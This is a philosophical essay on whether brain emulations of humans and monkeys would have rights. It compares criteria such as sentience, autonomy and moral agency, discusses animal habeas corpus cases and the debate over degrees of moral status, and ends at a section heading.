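Under a fidelity criterion, an emulation would have rights if it matched its source brain closely enough. The best argument for this is that nobody knows which features of a brain produce experience, but human brains do produce it, so the more closely an emulation copies one, the less theory is needed to infer that it has experiences too. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a human brain emulation of sufficiently high fidelity would be conscious, but they do not propose fidelity as the line between welfare protection and rights, and apparently nobody else does either.

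Fidelity to the original brain would be a bad test for rights. A perfect copy of a macaque is as faithful as a perfect copy of a person, so the ordinary monkey would get rights along with the newborn. The enhanced monkey would lose them, because adding language makes it less like any macaque. The damaged adult would fail because the copying caused the damage. Yet if another laboratory accurately scanned a patient who already had the same damage and ended up with an identical program, that emulation would pass, even though the two would feel the same things. The test gives no clear answer for the fragment, which may be an excellent copy of some regions but is a poor copy of a whole brain.

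### Sentience

In a dissent in Happy's case, Judge Rowan Wilson quoted Jeremy Bentham's remark that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. A being that feels has something at stake in how others treat it, however little it understands. The legal scholar Gary Francione goes further and holds that sentience alone gives an animal a right not to be property. On that view, an emulated mouse would have rights, and so would everything on the list except possibly the fragment.

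Writing for the majority in Happy's case, DiFiore also called animals sentient and listed New York's laws against torturing, neglecting and abandoning them, but she found no right to liberty. These positions are consistent. Sentience is an excellent reason for a welfare code, but a rights regime requires a further argument that painless killing or comfortable captivity also wrongs the being. The capacity for pain doesn't establish that by itself.

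### Awareness of oneself over time

One property that could separate welfare protection from rights is thinking of oneself as the same subject that existed earlier and will exist later. John Locke built his definition of a person around it. Michael Tooley gave the best-known modern argument for it in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972). He reasoned that a right to something depends on being able to want it, and that a being can't want its own future without some idea of itself as lasting. He concluded that only beings with that idea have a serious right to life. The criterion suits emulations rather well because it bears directly on deletion, which a welfare code hardly restricts.

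The enhanced monkey passes easily, since it can say what it wants to be doing next year. The fragment fails, the damaged adult probably fails, and the newborn fails for now. Tooley accepted that last result for living infants. The ordinary monkey is hard to place because, although it remembers, an animal can remember where food was without thinking of itself as having been there. The evidence for great apes is better. Judge Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, cited research showing that chimpanzees remember the past, plan ahead and recognise themselves in mirrors.

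Tooley's first step is open to doubt, because a baby can apparently have a right to an inheritance that it cannot conceive of, let alone want.

### Autonomy

The Nonhuman Rights Project builds its cases on autonomy. In its notes on a 2017 opinion by Webber, in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, the group defines autonomy as the ability to choose freely how to live one's life. Joyce Poole, an elephant researcher who gave evidence for Happy, defined it as self-determined behaviour, which an animal directs through some "non-observable, internal cognitive process" and not simply by reflex. On this argument, a right to liberty protects choosing, so any being that chooses has an interest in that right. Wills (2022), in *Case Commentary*, reports that the group also argues that denying Happy liberty merely because of her species conflicts with the common law's commitment to equality.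 Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, accepted autonomy as the ground of the right.

DiFiore complained that Rivera had left "autonomy" undefined and that the word could cover a vast number of species. Under Poole's definition, it does cover a great many. The ordinary monkey would qualify, because macaques choose their companions, and a damaged adult that turns towards one voice and away from another might too. The newborn's reactions are perhaps too close to reflexes to qualify. If autonomy instead means forming a plan for one's life and being able to revise it, only the enhanced monkey has it.

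Poole's wording is also hard to apply to software. Read literally, her definition would exclude every process in an emulation, because all of them are observable. She presumably meant processes hidden from someone watching the animal. The definition then depends on the contrast between cognition and reflex, but an engineer reading the program would see simulated neurons firing in both cases.

### Moral agency

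Fahey defines a moral agent as one who "can freely choose to act as morality requires". The legal version of the criterion is whether a being can bear duties and answer for breaking them. The argument for it is based on reciprocity. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Judge Peters (2014) reasoned that society extends rights in exchange for a spoken or implied agreement to accept responsibilities. The case concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee, who could not accept responsibilities.

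Among the test cases, only the enhanced monkey might qualify. Language and long-range planning would let it understand a rule, but it might not care about the rule or be able to restrain itself.

### The verdicts side by side

The table treats each criterion as the only requirement for rights. A being with no rights would still come under a welfare code if it can feel.

| Criterion | Fragment | Damaged adult | Newborn | Ordinary monkey | Enhanced monkey |
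|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human origin | rights | rights | rights | no rights | no rights |
| High fidelity | unclear | no rights | rights | rights | no rights |
| Sentience | unclear | rights | rights | rights | rights |
| Awareness of oneself over time | no rights | probably no rights | no rights yet | unclear | rights |
| Autonomy as choosing | no rights | unclear | probably no rights yet | rights | rights |
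| Autonomy as planning a life | no rights | no rights | no rights yet | no rights | rights |
| Moral agency | no rights | no rights | no rights yet | no rights | probably rights |

Human origin and moral agency conflict most, agreeing only about the ordinary monkey. Human origin concerns where a being came from, while moral agency concerns what it can undertake to do for others. If humans are not the only moral agents, there is no reason to expect the two to coincide. Fidelity conflicts with planning and moral agency over the enhanced monkey, because any improvement to an emulation makes it a less faithful copy.

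The conflict between sentience and awareness over time is milder. They give different results for the damaged adult and the newborn, but sentience is best suited to judging the wrong of causing pain, and awareness over time to judging the wrong of deletion. Someone could accept both by giving everything that feels a firm claim against torture, and a claim to life only to beings that can look ahead. Autonomy as choosing and moral agency give different results for the ordinary monkey, which can prefer one thing to another without understanding that it owes anyone anything.

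Many people would probably want rights for the newborn, the damaged adult and the enhanced monkey, but not for the ordinary monkey or for a fragment that feels nothing. No row of the table gives that result. A combined rule could, by giving rights to any emulation that is sentient and either comes from a human scan or can plan a life. But the human-scan condition needs its own defence, and Schwitzgebel and Garza would reject it because they think only psychological and social properties matter directly. They leave open which of those properties count, and allow that past, future and even merely possible ones may, which gives the newborn a better chance of rights than the table does.

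### Equality above a threshold

Most of these properties come in degrees. Some people plan far better than others, but few people think good planners have a stronger right to life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls addressed this with what he called a range property. Being inside a circle is an example, because some points lie nearer the centre than others but all of them are equally inside. Rawls thought human equality was based on a property of this kind, so that anyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good is owed equal justice, however far above the minimum they are.

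Rawls counted the capacity even before it develops, so infants qualify, and the newborn emulation presumably would too. The enhanced monkey might. Rawls admitted that people who have permanently lost the capacity present a difficulty, but he set them aside, so his account doesn't settle the case of the damaged adult.

The circle explains how unequal beings can have equal status, but not why anyone should draw it in a particular place. "Remembers at least as well as a macaque" and "has at least a thousand neurons" are range properties too. The circle also doesn't explain why, if the capacity matters so much, having more of it makes no difference.

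The political philosopher Ian Carter addresses that puzzle in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). He argues that once we know someone has the minimum capacities of a moral agent, respect requires us to treat them as opaque, which means not looking inside to grade how well they reason. People do differ in these capacities above the minimum, but we have a moral reason not to measure the differences. A government that assessed each citizen's judgement and adjusted their basic liberties to match would fail to respect them, even if its assessments were accurate.

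Carter's argument against examining a being's mind is a good reason for equality among those who qualify, but it is much less useful for setting the threshold. Somebody has to examine the mind at least once to find out whether the being has the minimum, and the argument applies only after that. Setting the threshold at the point where such an examination becomes insulting would not help much, because whether grading a macaque's mind insults the macaque is about as hard to settle as whether it has rights.

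People could respect an emulation in this way even though its makers can read every state it is in, because opacity in Carter's sense is a policy and doesn't require a mind to be unreadable. Schools, for example, test people's reasoning all the time, but electoral officials don't ask for the results. The policy would be much harder to keep with emulations, because engineers read a program's states to debug it, the readings stay on file, and an owner could use them to predict what the emulation will agree to.

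Bostrom and Shulman's proposal for policing private computers might help. They suggest a digital inspector with full access that would report only whether a crime was under way, then delete its memories of the inspection. A similar inspector could report that an emulation is above the threshold and forget by how much. This would not help the damaged adult, whose carers would have to keep inspecting it to treat it, much as doctors and parents do with patients and children. If the threshold were moral agency, the damaged adult would not be owed this kind of respect anyway.

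### How judges dealt with infants and the unconscious

Infants have been the main problem in court for anyone who ties rights to duties. Peters anticipated this in a footnote to the 2014 opinion, conceding that some humans are less able to bear duties than others but arguing that humans "collectively" have a unique ability to bear them. On this reasoning, a baby qualifies for rights because other members of its species can bear duties, but a chimpanzee must be able to bear them itself.

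In 2017 a second New York appeals court, in an opinion by Webber, rejected new petitions for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko, partly because they repeated earlier ones. The Nonhuman Rights Project had pointed out that infants and comatose people have rights without duties. The court replied that "these are still human beings, members of the human community".

Fahey quoted that answer the following year, when the state's highest court refused to hear an appeal. He agreed with the refusal on procedural grounds but thought the reasoning rested only on species. Anyone may seek habeas corpus for an infant child or a parent with dementia, he wrote, though neither can bear duties, and a being can be wronged even if it is incapable of wrongdoing. He would have asked directly whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, and he did not think the matter was a simple either/or.

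In Happy's case in 2022, the majority relied less on duties. DiFiore repeated that animals cannot bear them, individually or collectively, but mainly argued that the right depends on being human. Wilson rejected what remained of the contract theory. He argued that children and profoundly disabled adults never agreed to any contract, and that sharing a species with people who did doesn't make them parties to it, because one human cannot bind another without consent. We give them rights because we want to, he said, and could do the same for an elephant. He wanted courts to weigh the value of a confinement to the animal, its captor and society against the value of release. DiFiore thought this would make the outcome depend on each judge's view of where the animal would be better off.

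Rivera called the majority's logic circular: humans have the right to liberty because they are human. That criticism seems correct, but it doesn't show that autonomy should replace being human as the basis for the right. Both dissenters also pointed out that courts had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. The majority called the comparison "odious". The dissenters denied equating anyone with an elephant. Their legal point was that being someone's property had not prevented a captive from using the writ, which would matter a great deal for an emulation that a company owns.

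In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court held that five elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo could not use the state's habeas statute. Justice Berkenkotter (2025) wrote in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* that the statute covers "any person" and that the legislature meant human beings. Protection under this approach depends on being a person, not on passing a test of autonomy, so infants and unconscious adults qualify whatever their abilities. The approach offers no moral reason for drawing the line there, and the court left any change to the legislature.

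In Michigan, Judge Ackerman (2025) returned to the idea of a social contract in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, citing Thomas Hobbes's view that people cannot make covenants with animals, and held that seven chimpanzees were property. In July 2026, the state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Justice Welch (2026) dissented in the same case, objecting that this logic would deny habeas corpus to humans who cannot decide for themselves "due to age or infirmity". The following month, the Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider in its *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026).

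Hawaii's highest court agreed in June 2026 to consider the case of two Asian elephants, Mari and Vaigai. According to McKay's *Hawaii's Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants' Bid for Freedom* (2026), they have spent decades in a 1.5-acre enclosure. Blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the group argued there in November that the elephants have a legal right to liberty. A ruling for them would be the first of its kind in the United States, though in 2016 an Argentine court granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia and ordered her move to a sanctuary in Brazil.

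A sound emulation of a healthy adult human could sign contracts and stand trial, so it would meet Peters's test as an individual. But even this emulation might well fail DiFiore's test, since she said that extending personhood beyond "living humans" was not a matter for the courts. If the enhanced monkey could bear duties, that would contradict Peters's claim that only humans can.

DiFiore and Berkenkotter both held that habeas corpus was the wrong remedy for moving an elephant to a sanctuary, because the move would transfer the elephant between confinements rather than release it. This is also a practical obstacle for emulations, which could never be released in that sense because they have to run on somebody's computer. Fahey thought New York's courts had misread their own precedent, which allows a move to a different kind of institution. On his reading, a judge could order an emulation's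 transfer from a laboratory to a trustee.

### Vague lines and arbitrary lines

Judges who rejected these petitions worried about where recognition would end. DiFiore asked about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens. Ackerman wrote that an exception for intelligent animals "has no natural stopping point", and quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes's observation that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked.

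This objection confuses two complaints. A line is vague if nature has no sharp boundary there, and arbitrary if there is no good reason to draw it there. The voting age is vague because people mature gradually. The United States used 21 in most elections until 1971, and Austria uses 16. But a voting age isn't arbitrary in the way that a minimum height for voters would be. Maturity matters for voting, almost all five-year-olds lack it and most thirty-year-olds have it, and a fixed age avoids having to test each voter. The choice between 17 and 18 is partly a convention, but the difference in maturity is a good reason to choose 18 over five.

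A precise rule can still be indefensible, as one based on height would be. Human origin may have the same problem, since it is easy to apply in most cases but has no obvious bearing on whether someone may delete an emulation. Autonomy and awareness over time are vague, but they are relevant to confinement and deletion. "No natural stopping point" is therefore a weak objection to them as moral criteria, but a better objection to having judges apply them. A legislature can simply pick a threshold, as it does when it sets the age of majority at 18. A court has to justify its threshold from precedent and principle, and neither will yield an exact number.

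Drawing the line slightly too high can do more harm here than it does with voting. Nearly every child who is too young to vote will be old enough in a few years, so the line only delays their vote. The damaged adult may never improve, and if the line is slightly too high for it, the laboratory can delete it.

Engineers would also make the vagueness harder to ignore. A wide gap in language and foresight separates chimpanzees from typical human adults, because the early human relatives that once filled it are extinct. Lawmakers can put a line almost anywhere in that gap without deciding about another species. A laboratory working towards the enhanced monkey would produce many versions along the way, each with a little more language or foresight than the last, and some would be borderline cases.

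## Whether moral status comes in degrees

One way to handle borderline versions of the enhanced monkey is to let protection rise gradually with ability. Many people already think of animals this way, believing that they matter but less than people do. DeGrazia (2008), in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?*, notes that some people view foetuses similarly, and asks whether moral status comes in degrees. The phrase "sliding scale" can cover three separate claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

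### Three claims behind the sliding scale

Some beings have more at stake than others. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, compare a healthy adult human and a healthy cat, each confined to a single house. The human probably loses more, because human plans and relationships need more freedom of movement. Death usually harms the human more too. Confining or killing the human is therefore worse, but only because the harm is greater. An equal harm to the cat would count equally. Such differences are compatible with equal consideration and do not by themselves give any being a higher moral status.

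A more controversial claim is that the same harm matters less in some beings than in others. On this view, if a cat and a human suffer equally, the human's suffering still matters more. Philosophers call this unequal consideration of interests.

People can also mean that beings have unequal rights. One being may have a right that another lacks, or both may have it but a smaller benefit to others is enough to override it for one of them. Unequal rights don't require unequal weight, because two beings' pain can count equally when someone adds up harms and benefits, even if one of them has a right that forbids deciding the matter that way.

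### Equal pain in three emulations

Suppose a procedure causes the damaged adult, the ordinary monkey and the enhanced monkey the same pain, with a badness of 10. The numbers here are invented, since nobody can measure pain this precisely. For days afterwards the ordinary monkey is afraid of the room, a further harm of 3. The enhanced monkey dreads the next session and can't get on with its plans, a further harm of 6. The damaged adult forgets, so it suffers no further harm.

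Under unequal weight, the enhanced monkey's pain might count in full, the ordinary monkey's at half and the damaged adult's at a quarter. Under unequal rights, anyone who causes pain for others' benefit might have to expect a benefit more than 1,000 times as great as the pain if the enhanced monkey suffers it, more than 10 times as great if the ordinary monkey does, and merely greater than the pain if the damaged adult does.

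| | Damaged adult | Ordinary monkey | Enhanced monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain during the procedure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unequal interests: pain plus later harm | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Unequal weight: pain times 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Unequal rights: benefit needed to justify the pain | over 10 | over 100 | over 10,000 |

These weights follow present abilities. Someone who also counted what a being could have been, as Kagan does, would move the damaged adult up.

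A low moral weight matters less when there are many minds of the same kind. Suppose a technician can spare either one enhanced monkey, with a weight of 10, or five damaged adults, with a weight of 2.5 each. The adults come first because their weights add up to 12.5. If each adult had only a thousandth of the monkey's weight, it would take 1,001 of them to outweigh it, which is a small number for copies of a program, though it would be large for patients. With any fixed weight above zero, enough copies will outweigh the monkey, so a low weight doesn't justify ignoring a mind that its owner can run in bulk.

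Small benefits to enough people can also override a right. A drug that spared 10,001 people one unit of pain each would barely justify hurting the enhanced monkey. For the ordinary monkey, 101 people would be enough, and for the damaged adult, 11. Someone who wants firmer rights can refuse to add up small benefits to many people, or make the right absolute.

*On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status* (Timmer 2023) describes two ways of giving priority to beings with higher moral status, however many lower-status beings are affected. With lexical priority, the higher-status being's claim always comes first, so the enhanced monkey's headache would take priority over the agony of a million damaged adults. With exclusionary priority, a claim removes certain reasons from consideration instead of outweighing them, as when a right rules out any appeal to the greater good.

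Lexical priority seems far too strong between beings that differ only slightly. Timmer suggests restricting it to beings that are far apart, so that the top range has lexical priority over the bottom one, while neighbouring ranges only have different weights. This is hard to combine with adding up harms. If eleven beings in the bottom range outweigh one in the middle, and eleven in the middle outweigh one at the top, then 121 at the bottom should outweigh one at the top. But the lexical rule implies that no number of them can.

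### Whether the same pain can count for less

Singer and DeGrazia both hold that a being's intelligence can't affect how much a given amount of suffering matters. Singer's slogan is "pain is pain", and DeGrazia asks how intelligence could make a difference. Both accept that intelligence can affect how much a being suffers, since a person may dread an operation, or may bear it better because they understand its purpose.

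Kagan (2018) calls this view unitarianism, because it recognises only one moral status, and argues against it in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He reasons that the features that make a being matter, such as feeling and agency, come in degrees, so a being with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. He also argues from fairness, as Sebo (2019) explains in a review of Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less*. Many people think we should give priority to whoever is worse off. A mouse's life presumably contains much less good than even an unlucky person's, so if mice and people have equal status, we should apparently help the mice first. Kagan finds this implausible and concludes that mice have weaker claims.

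Sebo thinks everyone who matters morally matters equally, and objects to favouring a being twice, once for having more at stake and again by giving that stake more weight. In the invented figures, the enhanced monkey has 1.6 times as much at stake as the damaged adult, counting later harm. Applying the weights raises this to 6.4 times, and the monkey's ability to look ahead increases both its stake and its weight. Sebo also distrusts the intuitions behind Kagan's cases, because people underestimate animals and benefit from doing so. Rounding animals' status up to compensate wouldn't solve this, because the same bias would affect how far we rounded.

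McMahan, in *Suffering and Moral Status*, gives a better argument for unequal weight. He imagines "unconnected individuals", which feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, intentions, hopes or fears, so nothing in their minds links one moment to the next. He finds it hard to believe that causing pain to such a being, which is little more than the place where the pain occurs, is as bad as causing equal pain to a person. The damaged adult is close to this description, though it may still want things in the moment. McMahan also sets aside beings that will later develop connections, so his argument does not cover an emulation that will be repaired.

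In McMahan's example, an unconnected individual's suffering has a badness of 100 and a person's has a badness of 90. If the person's status doubles the strength of the reason to help, the person comes first, by 180 to 100. Kagan would more naturally set persons at 1 and multiply an animal's suffering by a fraction. McMahan would rather avoid fractions, because they imply that some suffering counts for less than its full badness. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between beings, since weights of 1, 2 and 4 have the same ratios as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It does matter when someone weighs pain against something that has no multiplier, such as a laboratory's costs.

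McMahan also describes a case that points the other way. When he had kidney stones, the pain seemed much of the time to fill his mind and stop him thinking. A dog or a chimpanzee could probably have almost the same experience. Suppose a stranger could relieve either McMahan or the animal, but not both, and tossed a coin and helped the animal. McMahan could complain that people owe each other some partiality, or that the pain was harming him more. He doubts that he could honestly complain that the stranger should have helped him because of his higher status. He is inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less than a person's equal suffering, but not much less, and he is uneasy about this conclusion.

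The kidney stone case seems a better guide than the case of the unconnected individuals. It is hard to imagine a person's pain without the dread and disrupted plans that usually come with it, which are extra harms. Pain that crowds out everything else makes a person rather like an unconnected individual for a while, but few people would think the pain matters less then. A defender of unequal weight can answer that the sufferer still has a person's capacities, but that only restates the view. Equal weight looks more plausible, at least for severe pain.

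### Killing and the threshold of respect

Killing is different, because unequal interests can't always explain why it seems worse to kill a person than an animal. McMahan describes a twenty-year-old who needs an organ within twelve hours. Surgeons could get one by killing a young pig that would otherwise live ten more years, or by secretly killing a terminally ill man who has a few days left, has no friends or relatives, and refuses to be killed for his organ. The man's organ is slightly more likely to work. McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, and most people would surely agree, even though the pig has the stronger interest in living.

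In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan explains such judgements by a threshold of respect. Below the threshold, how wrong it is to kill a being depends on its interest in staying alive. Persons are above the threshold and are owed equal respect, so killing one is as wrong as killing another. The law treats murder similarly. Killing a thirty-year-old is no worse a crime than killing a fifty-year-old, even though the younger victim usually loses far more life.

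On this account, deleting the enhanced monkey would be a grave wrong, and deleting the ordinary monkey would be a lesser one. If the damaged adult really is an unconnected individual, McMahan would consider it replaceable in Singer's sense.

Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects that any such threshold is arbitrary and attaches a major difference in status to an insignificant difference in mind. McMahan has proposed an intermediate status to address this, but Ebert argues that it doesn't solve the problem. An extra level makes each step smaller but adds a second boundary at which a tiny difference changes a being's status.

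McMahan himself gives two reasons to doubt that there is a sharp threshold in nature. A child's mind develops gradually, so there is no week in which the child goes from an animal's status to a person's, and our ancestors' minds also evolved gradually. He thinks both facts favour a gradualist view, on which rights grow stronger as capacities increase. But he admits that a fully gradualist view conflicts with the idea that all people are equal.

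### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described an especially sharp division between animals and people. We would try to maximise the happiness of all beings that can be happy, but with strict limits on what anyone may do to people. We could sacrifice an animal if others gained more than it lost, but not a person, because, as Immanuel Kant argued, we must never use people merely as means. Nozick did not endorse the scheme, and doubted that utilitarianism was a complete account of how we should treat even animals.

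This hybrid assigns unequal rights without having to weigh interests unequally. An ordinary monkey's pain would count as much as a person's, but only the person could veto an experiment. Animals would be much better protected than they are under present welfare codes. DeGrazia and Millum consider an experiment that causes fifty mice moderate pain. If the pain counts equally, the expected benefit must outweigh all of it plus the other costs, and the experiment must also be better than every reasonable alternative, including computer models and not doing the research at all.

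According to Sebo's summary, Kagan rejects the hybrid because the abilities that seem to give people rights, such as agency and autonomy, come in degrees, and many animals have some of them. He would give animals rights too, with a threshold for overriding them that rises with status. A fish's right not to be killed would then be much easier to override than a person's.

DeGrazia and Millum start from the hybrid view and end up fairly close to Kagan on rights, though they still give interests equal weight. They think persons need rights because they have a narrative identity, meaning they understand their own lives as something like a story. Their example is Abe, a new father and former champion rower whose country conscripts him to train for the Olympics. Even if the country gains more than Abe loses, the training wrecks the family life he has built his plans around. A being that lives from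 moment to moment has no such plans, so DeGrazia and Millum see less reason to protect it from trade-offs.

They admit that awareness of one's own life over time comes in degrees. A two-year-old may try to do well at toilet training so that his mother will be pleased when she comes home, and a dog may hide a bone to fetch later. So they give such beings weaker rights, which become stronger as this awareness increases. The enhanced monkey would have full rights and the ordinary monkey probably weaker ones. The damaged adult would have neither full nor weaker rights, although its pain would still count equally.

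DeGrazia and Millum argue against giving full rights to everything that feels. They imagine parents of two children whose house is full of rats that probably carry disease. They think the parents may kill the rats if gentler methods fail, which would be hard to justify if each rat had a person's right to life. They add that if all sentient beings had full rights and insects turned out to be sentient, we would be violating rights on an enormous scale, which they find implausible. The insect case is weaker evidence than the rat case, because people have a strong interest in not having to worry about insects.

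### Ranking people

If greater mental complexity gives a macaque higher status than a turtle, it is unclear why it shouldn't also give one person higher status than another. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls this the variations objection, because people vary in rationality, capacity to care, and everything else that might give them status. DeGrazia and Millum think it undermines every form of unequal weight. A continuous scale ranks some people above others. Defenders of a scheme with only two levels, one for persons and one for animals, have to explain why the difference between a mouse and a dog doesn't matter when the difference between a dog and a person does.

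Kagan first replies that the differences between ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we can ignore them in practice. He realises that this won't reassure everyone, and proposes replacing the continuous scale with a few steps. He appeals to what he calls practical realism, the idea that we should judge moral rules by how well real people, with limited knowledge and motivation, could follow them. People couldn't reliably sort animals into twenty levels, so he expects half a dozen levels at most.

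One level would be for persons. Purely as an illustration, Kagan suggests five more: great apes, dolphins, whales and squid; dogs, pigs and parrots; rabbits, cows and squirrels; other birds, fish and reptiles; and insects and spiders. We would normally place an animal by its species, because examining each individual's mind would take too long, but we would move obvious exceptions. If a special vitamin turned a golden retriever into a person who wrote poetry and discussed its plans for next summer, we would place it with the persons. The enhanced monkey would move up for the same reason.

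Kagan's practical realism could have the awkward result of giving the damaged adult emulation a lower status than a hospital patient with exactly the same mental life. Kagan thinks severely impaired humans might end up on a high level, possibly the same one as everyone else, partly because we are bad at identifying those who fall just short of being persons, and partly because we may be unable to bring ourselves to treat them as less. Both reasons are weaker for the emulation, because engineers can inspect its program and many people may feel little for it.

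A similar worry applies to healthy people. Kagan accepts that the number of levels of moral status could rise if we were better at telling minds apart, although he doubts that ordinary adults would ever need more than one. But if our poor judgement of minds keeps people equal, better measurement threatens that equality. Carter's argument that respect forbids grading people's reasoning is a safer basis for equality, since it holds even when the grades would be accurate.

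### Beings above persons

If status rises with mental capacities, nothing obvious stops it from rising above ours. Engineers who can give a macaque long-range planning might later give an emulation a far better memory than any human has, or much better moral judgement. If such a being's pain had ten times the weight of a person's, sparing it a given pain would matter as much as sparing ten people the same pain.

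The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than persons. In his view, a person is a being that can give and respond to reasons and answer for what it does, and all persons have the same status. A being that did this brilliantly would be more admirable than we are, but it wouldn't have a higher moral status. DeGrazia replies that far superior beings would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals. They might regard our prejudice and weakness of will much as we regard a dog's lack of foresight.

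Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also argues that Buchanan's response fails. He allows that beings of higher status might leave ordinary people with less immunity to permissible harm, but argues that this need not make the overall distribution of immunity worse. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* has the stronger thesis that anyone who gives persons a higher status out of respect for their capacities is committed to giving radically enhanced persons a higher one still. Kagan accepts that there could be beings with a higher status than ours. He finds this humbling but not unacceptable, and thinks such beings would still have strong duties to us.

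Buchanan has a good answer if the capacity that gives people rights is all-or-nothing. Accountability may be all-or-nothing for legal purposes, but a ten-year-old is more accountable than a four-year-old and less accountable than most adults. Anyone who bases people's higher status on their having more of some capacity cannot give Buchanan's answer. Nozick saw this danger for his own hybrid view and suggested that the ban on sacrificing people might forbid sacrificing them only for other people, not for beings above them. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should hesitate to assume that people may sacrifice animals.

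Unequal interests do not completely remove the problem. A superior being might have far more to lose from death, so equal consideration could favour saving it first. But a person's pain would still count as much as the same pain in the superior being, and the person's right not to be sacrificed could remain just as strong.

### What the weights would measure

Anyone who accepts that moral status comes in degrees still has to explain what determines how much weight each being gets. Kagan relies on four features: capacity for well-being, capacity for agency, what the being could become, and what it could have been. There is no agreed way to measure any of them, or to decide how much agency makes up for a smaller capacity for well-being.

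Brain size is easier to measure. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives arguments for and against using it to assign moral weight, and leaves the question open. If a "Mouse+" had a brain containing everything in a mouse's brain and a good deal more, perhaps the extra should count for something. On the other hand, a stubbed toe may involve more neurons in a person than a fatal electric shock does in a fly, even though the stubbed toe is minor and the shock could be the worst thing the fly ever experiences.

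The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. A human brain has roughly fourteen times as many neurons as a macaque's, so if moral weight followed neuron count, the damaged adult would count for far more than either monkey. If it followed planning ability, the enhanced monkey would come first and the damaged adult last. For software, it is unclear what to count, because engineers could run the same mind on duplicated hardware, or model each neuron in more detail, and do far more computation without changing what the mind feels.

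Timmer also points out that one being might have more rights than another, while the other's rights have more weight. To place both in a single ranking, we would have to convert number of rights into weight, and there may be no sensible way to do that.

A more basic objection is that no property makes anyone's interests weigh more. Wendler (2023), in *Degrees of Moral Status*, raises it against what he calls two-factor accounts, on which one property, such as sentience, gives a being moral status and another, such as rationality, raises that status. One of his challenges is the problem of relevance. Sentience is relevant to whether pain matters because without it there would be no pain. But if a person and a cat suffer equally, why should the person's ability to do algebra make the suffering matter more? DeGrazia and Millum ask the same question and find no good answer.

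Wendler also challenges defenders of degrees of moral status to justify a threshold. If they want people to be equal, they have to say where status stops rising and why, which Rawls's circle did not explain. Wendler's *Life Without Degrees of Moral Status* (2023) disputes the common belief that people matter significantly more than animals, which helps explain why we cage, experiment on and eat animals.

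A defender of degrees could reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that "persons matter more" is no more mysterious than "pain matters". The case of the pig and the dying man gives this reply some support. But the case supports a right not to be killed, which the man's refusal and his awareness of his own life explain. It does not show that his headache would matter more than the pig's.

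### Different protections for different minds

In *When Should We Protect AI?*, Mikeda (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gradation. With gradation in weight, all beings that matter get the same types of protection, but those protections carry more weight for some beings than for others. With gradation in content, the types of protection differ. A being that can suffer is protected from suffering, one with a continuing sense of itself is also protected from having its memory erased, and one that can pursue its own goals gets some freedom to do so. Mikeda proposes gradation in content, with protections within each level weighted by the strength of the evidence, so that the weights reflect doubt about a mind rather than the importance of a mind we already understand.

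Mikeda claims to avoid Wendler's objection by tying each protection to a particular capacity. That seems right, though Mikeda thereby concedes most of what Wendler wants. Language lets the enhanced monkey understand a proposed experiment and refuse it, so a right to be asked serves a purpose for this monkey that it wouldn't serve for the ordinary one. Language doesn't make the enhanced monkey's pain more important. The ordinary monkey could still have a claim to company and to freedom from pain, and the damaged adult's claim against pain would be just as strong.

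People's rights can also differ in content without ranking one person above another. Timmer tentatively suggests that children may have a right to unstructured play that adults lack, while adults have a right to self-determination that children lack. Neither group has a higher status as a result. Similarly, a superior emulation might have additional rights suited to abilities we don't have, without weakening anyone's existing rights. As long as protections don't conflict, we don't need a common unit to compare them.

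Some conflicts still require arithmetic. If a server can keep only one emulation running, someone has to compare what each would lose. Under equal consideration, equal losses count equally, but that doesn't determine how much a macaque loses when it loses a year of life. The weaker rights that DeGrazia and Millum favour are even harder to apply, because they give way at a lower threshold, which someone has to set. In the invented figures, the ordinary monkey's right gave way to a benefit ten times greater than its pain. It is easy to explain why that threshold should be lower than a person's, but hard to explain why it should be ten rather than fifty.

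The claim to life is the most serious difficulty for gradation in content. If that claim requires awareness of one's own future, the damaged adult has no protection from painless deletion. Giving its pain more weight wouldn't help, because the deletion would cause none. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill a living patient with the same losses needs another basis for the right to life.

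## How uncertainty about an emulation's mind should affect its protection

The test cases stipulate facts that no laboratory could be sure of, such as that the damaged adult feels pain. Engineers with a real emulation would have a running program, some recordings and several rival theories of consciousness. If they gave an emulation with a small chance of being a person a small part of a person's protection, they would be confusing "probably not a person" with "partly a person". The two call for different conduct even when a calculation gives them the same weight.

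### A one-in-five chance and a one-fifth share

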